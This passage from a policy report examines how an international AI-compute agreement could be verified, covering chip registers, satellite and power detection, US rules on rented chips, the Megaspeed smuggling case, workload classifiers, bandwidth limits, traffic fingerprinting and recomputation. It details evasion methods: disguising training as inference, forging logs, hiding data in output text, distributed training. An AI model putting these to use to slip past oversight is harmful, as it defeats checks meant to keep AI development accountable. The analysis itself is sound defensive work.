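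Physical counts don't depend on the chip's security. Inspectors read serial numbers in the racks and compare them with the register, which MIRI says they could start doing almost immediately with current technology. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. An owner might move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so inspectors would need to visit several sites at once or seal the racks. Even a perfect count can't reveal chips that were never registered.

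### What satellites, cooling and power reveal

Governments can search for unregistered chips by looking for the buildings that house them. A large cluster needs a lot of power, and it needs a lot of cooling because AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The next table combines the signs described in *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization.

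| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with major electrical connections | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months |
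| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 5 years |

Satellite imagery works well for finding data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. One image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level, a small sample. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10,000-chip figure rests on this analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

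Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Inspectors might be able to visit every site with an unexplained load of 10 megawatts, but there would be far too many sites to visit at 100 kilowatts. This method also needs the electricity company's help, and an owner can avoid detection this way by generating power on site.

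Other kinds of intelligence mostly help to confirm a suspicion. Sensors near a building can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground, although damping can hide them. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little about an ordinary training run because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. If enough people work at a site, informants may know about it even when it shows no outward sign.

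Deliberate concealment makes chips and data centres harder to find. A government could put chips in an existing factory that already uses a lot of power and has large cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that tracing leaves around a million chips unaccounted for, which limits the size of any hidden cluster. That limit is still high, since a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes.

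Remote detection is more useful when the compute limit is higher. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a ban at that level, but inspectors would have to rely much more on the inventory if the ban were set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft would allow more than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities. At 40% use in 16-bit arithmetic, the largest unmonitored cluster would perform 16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Its training times would be:

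- 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval: 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins: 156 million seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Their figures are the safer basis for a rule, since a violator would probably choose the faster 8-bit format.

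On either calculation, somebody with a single unmonitored cluster would need years to reach the threshold for the ban. The rule would also affect almost no private individuals, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

It does much less to enforce the approval requirement. The same cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days without anyone noticing, and it could exceed the draft's limit on post-training older models in about six months. Scher and colleagues accept some of this because they think training on 16 chips probably poses minimal risk.

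A violator could also use many small clusters together. The draft forbids owners from networking them to exceed the limit or moving them to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce this. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Under their timetable, authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years, even though the treaty text gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all of them.

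Consumer chips are a further difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether people could use them to violate an agreement. The MIRI draft would count them if their combined speed exceeded the limit. If a gaming card had a sixth of an H100's speed, about 100 cards would exceed it. Training a large model on gaming cards would be awkward because they have less memory and slower connections. Shops sell so many of them to the public that a sales register would mostly list people who play video games.

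### The American rule on rented chips

The United States is now testing some of these methods, though to restrict China's access to computing rather than to limit training everywhere. Its export controls covered shipments of advanced chips to China but left it unclear whether Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close that gap and, it says, stop companies from using remote computing to get around the controls on shipments (BIS, 2026).

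The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same requirement applies if the companies are from other countries under an American arms embargo, or from Macau.

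A chip's rating in this unit is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 is rated at about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days but would need more than 10 years for 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore too high to do much to enforce the MIRI draft's ban, but low enough to hinder frontier training.

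Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a single system. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, as long as no other Chinese customers pushed any of those providers over the threshold.

To apply the rule, chip suppliers need to know who uses the data centres they supply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of each data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the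 threshold. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

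The rule could substantially slow the growth of China's frontier compute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute in clusters suitable for frontier training, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each 10% of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. These are rough estimates, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in the capabilities of Chinese models, because Chinese developers can copy American models.

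In this case, the buildings are easy to find. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the compute. It is harder to find out who rents the chips and what for. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. One company runs two of the Johor sites and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS would have to check that such customers don't also train language models on the exempt chips.

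According to ChinaTalk, the rule also doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. The rule may face a legal challenge too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had supported a bill to give it that authority, which suggests BIS doubted it already had the authority.

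### What the Megaspeed investigation has established

The customer checks in the new rule depend on intermediaries telling the truth. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided Chinese firms with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, is under criminal investigation in the United States over possible violations of export controls. It has said its business is lawful.

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police then inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the case. Singapore is investigating whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia is conducting its own inquiry.

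Trade records show that a lot of equipment reached Southeast Asia. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. According to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia products after Nvidia stopped supplying it. A block on direct sales may therefore not stop a company from buying through others.

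The chips' current location is much less clear. NDTV reports that Indonesian police who raided another subsidiary found rows of racks without their chips. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many processors had gone to China. The empty racks do not show where the chips went.

The best physical evidence comes from Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes loan documents for a data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head. A borrower offered a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as collateral and gave its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Taiwan's Gigabyte had made the rack. Another company's loan documents described a server with similar chips. Both products need an American licence for export to China.

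Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site. Nobody has shown publicly whether the rack had a licence. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who bought the rack, but Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that the company is investigating. A register of transfers like the one in the MIRI draft would have recorded the buyer.

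A single rack of 72 chips, about the size of a very large fridge, can also exceed the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the rack has the capacity of 180 H100s, more than 11 times the limit. It could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over five months.

The case has already led to more inventory checks. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, and an audit of all restricted chips at the firm at the centre of the case. Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could reveal, for example, that a company imported 10,000 chips but used only enough power to run 2,000.

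### Old chips and untracked factories

Even a strict chip register would be incomplete at first, because companies have already sold millions of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. Many of these chips are probably scattered among small owners, but a government could buy or seize them and bring them together.

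This gap should shrink as old chips fail and faster ones replace them, provided all the new ones go on the register. That could take years. Even if only a tenth of a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s still worked, the remaining 10,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

Factories outside the tracked supply chain would keep adding uncounted chips. China is developing its own chip industry, and if it stayed out of an agreement, inspectors couldn't count what its factories produced. Members could refuse to sell China chipmaking equipment, but that would limit production without revealing how many chips China made.

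Under-reporting by a known chip factory is more plausible than a secret factory inside a member country. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a secret factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible today because of the size and complexity required, and predicts that one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. If a known factory made a million chips and declared 10% defective when the true figure was 8%, it could divert 20,000 working chips. To prevent this, inspectors would need to test the rejects or watch their destruction.

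### Training across many small sites

Developers usually train large models in one place, or in a few places linked by very fast connections, because the chips exchange results after every step. If they could train just as well over the ordinary internet, they could spread a forbidden run across buildings too small to attract attention. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives violators a reason to try this.

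Newer methods need much less communication between sites. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then share and combine their changes, and continue from the result. Sharing once every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 100, and compression reduces the traffic further.

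A set of changes to a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes when stored in 8-bit numbers. A site that sent one every half hour would use an average of 44 megabits per second, about as much as a few people streaming high-quality video. An intelligence agency would struggle to recognise a training run from that traffic.

Published runs show that the method works at a modest scale. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. By the parameter formula, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's approval level, although each group had only half the chips the draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

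In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers reported training the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the draft's ban threshold but about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. Both projects operated openly, so neither shows that a developer could keep such a run secret.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines, because they can generate rollouts with only occasional copies of the updated weights. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

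A violator could use these methods under the 16-chip rule. If it linked 100 clusters of 16 H100s and lost half their useful speed to slow connections and other problems, it would still complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 days, using chips that cost around $50 million at 2025 prices. Those 1,600 chips are about one in every 12,600 of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, so even a very accurate inventory could miss them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 10,000 such clusters and $5 billion of chips, which would be much harder to buy without leaving evidence in the sales records.

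## Checking what known chips are used for

Once inspectors have counted an operator's chips, they know what the operator could do with them. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s and says it uses them only to serve an approved model to customers. Those chips could also complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. An inspector would ideally read the company's code and watch it run, but the company has good reasons to refuse. Its weights are worth stealing, its code contains trade secrets, and the prompts belong to its customers.

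The evidence an inspector needs depends on the claim. Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. An operator might claim that its chips only run inference, that it serves a particular model that passed certain tests, or that its training follows agreed code and data. Physical signs such as power use can support the first claim. The other two need evidence about the content of the work, which somebody has to examine without exposing it.

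### Recognising training from power and heat

The backward passes and weight updates in training change a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code, weights or data and without slowing the chips.

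Even with that accuracy, the classifier would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training, which would mean roughly 3,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 that was only serving customers. Inspectors could wait for repeated flags, since a large training run lasts for weeks, but this won't help if a harmless job resembles training every time it runs.

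Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds in which they tried to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to catch it. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the multi-chip attempts that used disguises it had not yet seen, though the largest of these attempts used only eight chips. The most successful disguises came from an evader who knew how the classifier worked, and it caught between 43% and 87% of them. One of these disguises was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that training took up less than half of each.

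All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones from a compliant job. To prevent this, the chip would need a protected way to read its own sensors and a secret key to sign the readings.

An inspector can measure a chip's power supply instead of relying on the chip itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw during the weight update, which occurs because memory speed limits that step.

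They then tried four ways of making training look like inference. The table shows how much of the disguised training they detected. The ranges reflect uncertainty across the 17 models they tested.

| Disguise | Classifier trained only on honest work | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
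| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing inference with training of a small add-on to the model | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the detection rate for the last disguise to at least 98% with the better classifier. However, the experiment used only one chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, so inspectors would need longer recordings for a large run that updates its weights less often than every five seconds.

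The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari think such losses make evasion uneconomic at the frontier. That may be true for a company racing its competitors, but a government with spare chips might accept the slowdown. At a 69% loss, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over nine days instead of three.

Baker and colleagues regard this kind of classification as a supplement to other checks, because it is too coarse to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. It is most useful where the rule bans all training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest making it more precise by first measuring the chips' power draw while an inspector reviews the code. Afterwards, the inspector would only check that the power draw still matched that baseline.

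### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart describe pods of, for example, 128 chips, which would have fast connections inside each pod but a slow connection to the outside. The pods could still generate text for users, which needs far less bandwidth than training a model across pods.

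A rough calculation shows the size of the difference:

- Serving: if each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes up four bytes, a pod sends out about 1 megabyte per second.
- Training: one set of changes to a model with 10¹¹ parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 200 gigabytes.
- At 1 megabyte per second, sending that set once would take more than two days. Developers usually do it after every training step.

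The bandwidth limit has to be tight. AI companies often send each token to the customer separately, in a package of around 200 bytes. A limit high enough to allow this would be about 51 megabytes per second. At that rate, the same exchange would take only 65 minutes, which is fast enough that methods such as DiLoCo could work between pods. Inspectors would do better to require companies to send text in a more compact form.

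A pod can still train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about 62 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only 226 days for 10²⁴. They could reach 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft treaty starts to require approval, in just over two days. Pods of this size would therefore be much more effective at enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon. It requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling and then keep watching the site, because a single hidden fast link between pods would let operators get around the limit. The method works better for text than for video, because video takes far more bandwidth to deliver.

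### When training looks like serving

Classification and bandwidth limits both rely on training and inference being different activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. Generating rollouts is inference, and it takes two-thirds of the compute if the model trains on one in six of the tokens it generates, or 87% if it trains on one in 20.

The operator can split reinforcement learning between different chips. Of 9,000 chips, 6,000 might generate rollouts while 3,000 update the weights. A power probe on any of the 6,000 would correctly show inference, and the operator could say those chips were serving customers. Bandwidth limits would not prevent this either, because rollouts are text, which needs little bandwidth. The pods generating rollouts would periodically need new copies of the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, an 8-bit copy of a model with 10¹¹ parameters would take about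 27 hours to arrive, so the pods would be using weights at least a day old. That would hinder reinforcement learning but probably not prevent it.

Synthetic data causes a similar problem, because a cluster that never trains a model can spend months generating training text for one in another country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the physical signatures of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

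Training still requires updating the weights somewhere, so inspectors can keep using power readings to check a ban on training on certain chips. But they can't use those readings to measure how much compute went into developing a model if rollouts count towards the total. To measure that, they need to know which model produced a piece of text, what prompt it was answering, and whether the text later entered a training run.

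### Fingerprinting the traffic in and out of a cluster

One way to collect this evidence is to record everything that enters or leaves the data centre, but give the verifier only a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes a device that would work like this:

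1. The device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, and all traffic passes through it.
2. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only those to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that the result produces the same hash.

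If the device works, an operator that secretly trains a model risks discovery by sending it out through these links. The operator could still train the model and keep it inside. The design also depends on there being no other way out, such as a hidden radio or an employee with a hard drive, so guards and cameras would have to cover the building.

Nobody has built the complete device, so its costs are estimates. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips serving text at full speed would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. That would fill 45,000 large hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The figure excludes the servers and electricity needed to run the drives, but it also assumes very wasteful storage, and compression and more compact packaging could greatly reduce the volume. According to the paper, a demonstration device should take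 a small team of engineers a few months to build.

The biggest remaining leak is through the model's output text. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt because of rounding differences in the chips, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could hide a message in them. The paper estimates this leak at 0.1 bits per token, which comes to 40 megabits per second across 200,000 chips. At that rate, an operator could send out a stolen or secret one-terabyte model in under three days.

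This is a worst case in which the operator controls every output. The leak would shrink if AI companies used software that gives exactly the same answer each time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for its own large model and reports little loss of speed.

The hashes also need to keep customers' answers private from the verifier. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and work out the answers by looking for matches. Hashing at least 10 tokens together would make this impractical.

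### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation is a way to check that an operator's record of its work is true. The operator logs its code and data and saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. It sends the verifier hashes of these records as it makes them, so that any later changes can be detected. The verifier then picks random segments of the log. For each segment, a trusted machine loads the model copy saved at the start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. For inference, the machine reruns a sample of prompts.

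Baker and colleagues recount that Hengrui Jia and others proposed "proof-of-learning" in 2021, in which someone repeats parts of a training run to confirm that the developer carried it out. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied the approach to checking compliance with rules on large training runs, with chips keeping records for inspectors. The same year, Dami Choi and others developed "proof-of-training-data", which aims to show what data a model was trained on and to detect forged records.

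Forgery is a problem because a training log can be reproducible but false. An operator might join parts of two different runs and present them as one. Every segment except the one at the join would pass a check, and a random sample would probably miss that one, so the verifier also needs quick tests it can run on every segment. The operator might also order the training data to steer the model towards weights that the operator had already obtained in some other way. Requiring random starting weights and a random data order prevents this.

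The training data can't be put in a random order when the model generates it while learning, as in much reinforcement learning, so the verifier would have to check how the operator generated the data. Baker and colleagues think this may work but note that researchers have done only limited experiments on any of these defences. Malicious code is another risk, because a program could appear to train a model while only copying in finished weights hidden in the data.

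### How many segments to check

Suppose 1% of the segments in a log are false and the verifier draws 300 at random. The chance of catching at least one is:

- Chance that a single segment is honest: 0.99.
- Chance that all 300 are honest: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.
- Chance of drawing at least one false segment: 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%.

In general, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of segments that are false and n is the number checked. The length of the log hardly affects this chance. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs to check about 3,000 segments for a 95% chance of catching one.

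A small percentage of a big company's compute can still be a large training run. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.08% of that, and 300 checks would have a 21% chance of finding it. The verifier would need about 3,800 checks for a 95% chance. It therefore makes sense to base the sample size on the smallest run the agreement forbids.

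The amount of computation needed to repeat segments depends on their size. If each one contains eight chip-hours of work, a trusted cluster of 100 H100s could repeat 3,800 of them in about 13 days. But if the operator trains on 10,000 chips and saves the model every 10 minutes, each segment contains about 1,700 chip-hours, and repeating the same number would require more than 700 H100s running all year. Saving the model more often would reduce this but require more storage.

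### Work that nobody logged

Checking samples of the log can show only that the logged entries are accurate. If an operator runs a forbidden job and never logs it, the verifier could check every segment and find nothing wrong. The verifier also has to show that the logged work accounts for nearly all the time on the chips, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting.

An operator could free up time for hidden work by overstating how long its declared work took. If a job ran at 40% utilisation and the operator claimed 30%, a quarter of the declared time would be free. It could also log a job twice or add pointless calculations to the declared code without running them. The verifier can look for duplicates and test how fast the declared code runs.

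Power sensors help because a chip waiting for data should draw less power than one doing hidden work. But power is an imprecise guide to computation. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90% depending on the job. They expect these methods to work best where a small amount of undeclared compute is tolerable.

Recording the traffic between chips inside the cluster would give more direct evidence, but there is so much of it that a recorder could keep only a sample. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. The links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

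The verifier could also try to leave no memory for a hidden job by filling nearly all the spare memory with random data and asking for it back. A cluster that had overwritten the data with another model couldn't return it.

### Reports signed by the chip

A chip could itself report what it has done. It would start only with approved software, a feature called secure boot. That software would record which code, model and data the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. A count of the signed records, kept where the operator can't alter it, would show whether the operator had deleted any.

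Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error, because it observes the computation directly. The verifier would learn little beyond the signed statement. The start-up Lucid Computing is developing software that would run in the protected area of an AI chip and report only whether the chip is running a specific model or being used for training, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*.

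The method works only if nobody extracts the key or gets around the protections, and chipmakers have a poor record of preventing this. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's technologies of this kind. Software updates usually can't fix a hardware flaw, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

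Parts of the technology already exist. *Beyond Training* rates signed proof that inference ran inside a protected area as feasible in the near term, but says certificates for each output still need research. It gives the same rating to zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents.

### A data centre that both sides trust

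Recomputation requires a place to repeat the work. The verifier could copy the operator's model if this were done in the verifier's data centre, and the operator could fake the results if it were done in the operator's. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control between the two. The verifier would supply, secure and run the computers in an inner room, while the operator would control the outer room, search people as they left, and block all communication except an agreed amount of data, which could be as little as a yes or no.

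*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar facility, possibly in a neutral country, and simple verification devices in ordinary data centres. It concludes that countries can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate already assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites and that some of the chips do secret government work. An agreement that exempted military computing might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart say the shared infrastructure would be difficult to achieve.

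Engineers have begun to test some of the parts. Amodo says it is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200s, combining network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small differences between runs. It is also working on ways to hash traffic, measure power and wipe memory. Amodo describes a test site at Lucid where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish what they find, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company selling verification equipment has little reason to publicize the equipment's weaknesses. Amodo's account gives no results from either project.

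The next table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Secrets exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | Whether a chip is probably training | Protected, signed readings | Type and timing of work | Tested on up to eight chips; protection not ready |
| External power probe | The same, without trusting the chip | Probes on the hardware | Type and timing of work, perhaps some details of the model | Tested on one chip |
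| Bandwidth limits | That pods can't easily train together | Control of cabling and continued monitoring | Layout of the cluster | Feasible with minor changes |
| Traffic fingerprints | That recorded traffic matches declared work | Devices on every outside link, and a secure building | Hashes; some contents, inside the secure facility | Design only |
| Recomputation | That sampled log entries are true | Logs, saved models and a trusted cluster | Code, data and weights, inside the cluster | Pilot under construction |
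| Signed chip reports | What code, model and data a chip used | Secure hardware in every chip | Little beyond the signed statement | Limited versions exist; security doubtful |

### When countries don't trust each other's hardware

China may reject American verification equipment, and the United States would have similar doubts about Chinese equipment. The operator fears that a foreign device will steal its models or sabotage its data centre, and the verifier fears false reports from chips designed in the operator's country. Free Times mentions that Nvidia faced criticism in China in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

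One proposed answer is to inspect the equipment. Both sides could agree on a simple, public design, watch the factory, and take apart randomly chosen devices. Taking apart a chip means removing one layer at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. The fingerprinting paper cites a 2026 survey that concluded no single technique of this kind gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

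The paper's design tries to avoid needing a trusted chip. Its device sends hashes to the verifier along an optical fibre, and a simple glass component splits the light so that the operator receives the same signal and can confirm that only the expected hashes are leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either side reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. Where the device needs a processor, it can use a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, which makes it harder for the maker to plant a useful flaw.

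This is a persuasive answer for recording traffic, but recomputation still needs powerful AI chips that somebody has made. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on the verifier's chips. The verifier's chips would then normally give slightly different results from the operator's, which leaves more room to hide something. The verifier could instead imitate the operator's chips in software on computers it trusts, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so the verifier could check only very small pieces of work.

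The fingerprinting paper suggests another option, which is to repeat the work on the operator's type of chip while monitoring everything that goes in and out. A compromised chip would then have to produce the right answer without outside help. It could still contain a hidden flaw that makes certain false records appear correct, so the verifier would want to repeat at least a few of the same segments on chips from a different maker.

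## Inspections, secrecy and how much doubt to accept

Most of these technical checks need somebody on site. An inspector has to fit the power probes or network taps, make sure nobody has bypassed them, and look for chips they don't cover. Governments have used inspections for decades to check compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, so they could probably use inspections for AI before the newer devices are ready.

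### What inspectors can do on site

A satellite image can show that a building has cooling towers, but an inspector can go inside, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. Inspectors can also trace the cables to check for hidden fast links between groups of chips, and examine the seals on server cases. A seal shows if somebody has opened a case, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Inspectors can ask technicians about a locked room or a new cable before their managers have time to prepare an explanation.

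Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One is to compare a building with its plans, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. The other is to install tamper-evident cameras and inspect them on site.

Wasil and colleagues propose sending inspectors to chip factories and AI developers as well as data centres. At a developer, inspectors could interview staff, read documents and training records, and perhaps review code. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers, so a visit to a data centre probably won't reveal a forbidden training run unless the chips keep logs of their activity.

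*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as feasible now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a much more demanding standard from Brundage and others, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous checks for active deception. They did not consider it feasible yet. Inspectors could therefore start counting chips soon, but detecting deception by a determined operator would be much harder.

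### Routine visits, continuous presence and challenge inspections

Inspectors make routine visits to check what an operator has declared. The IAEA works mainly this way. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit regularly to check the records, measure the material and replace seals. Inspectors could similarly visit a declared data centre every month to recount the chips and test the monitoring equipment.

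At a few important sites, inspectors might stay permanently. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and checked what came out of its gates. The factory still made a permitted missile that, inside its container, was hard to tell from a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed part of the missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

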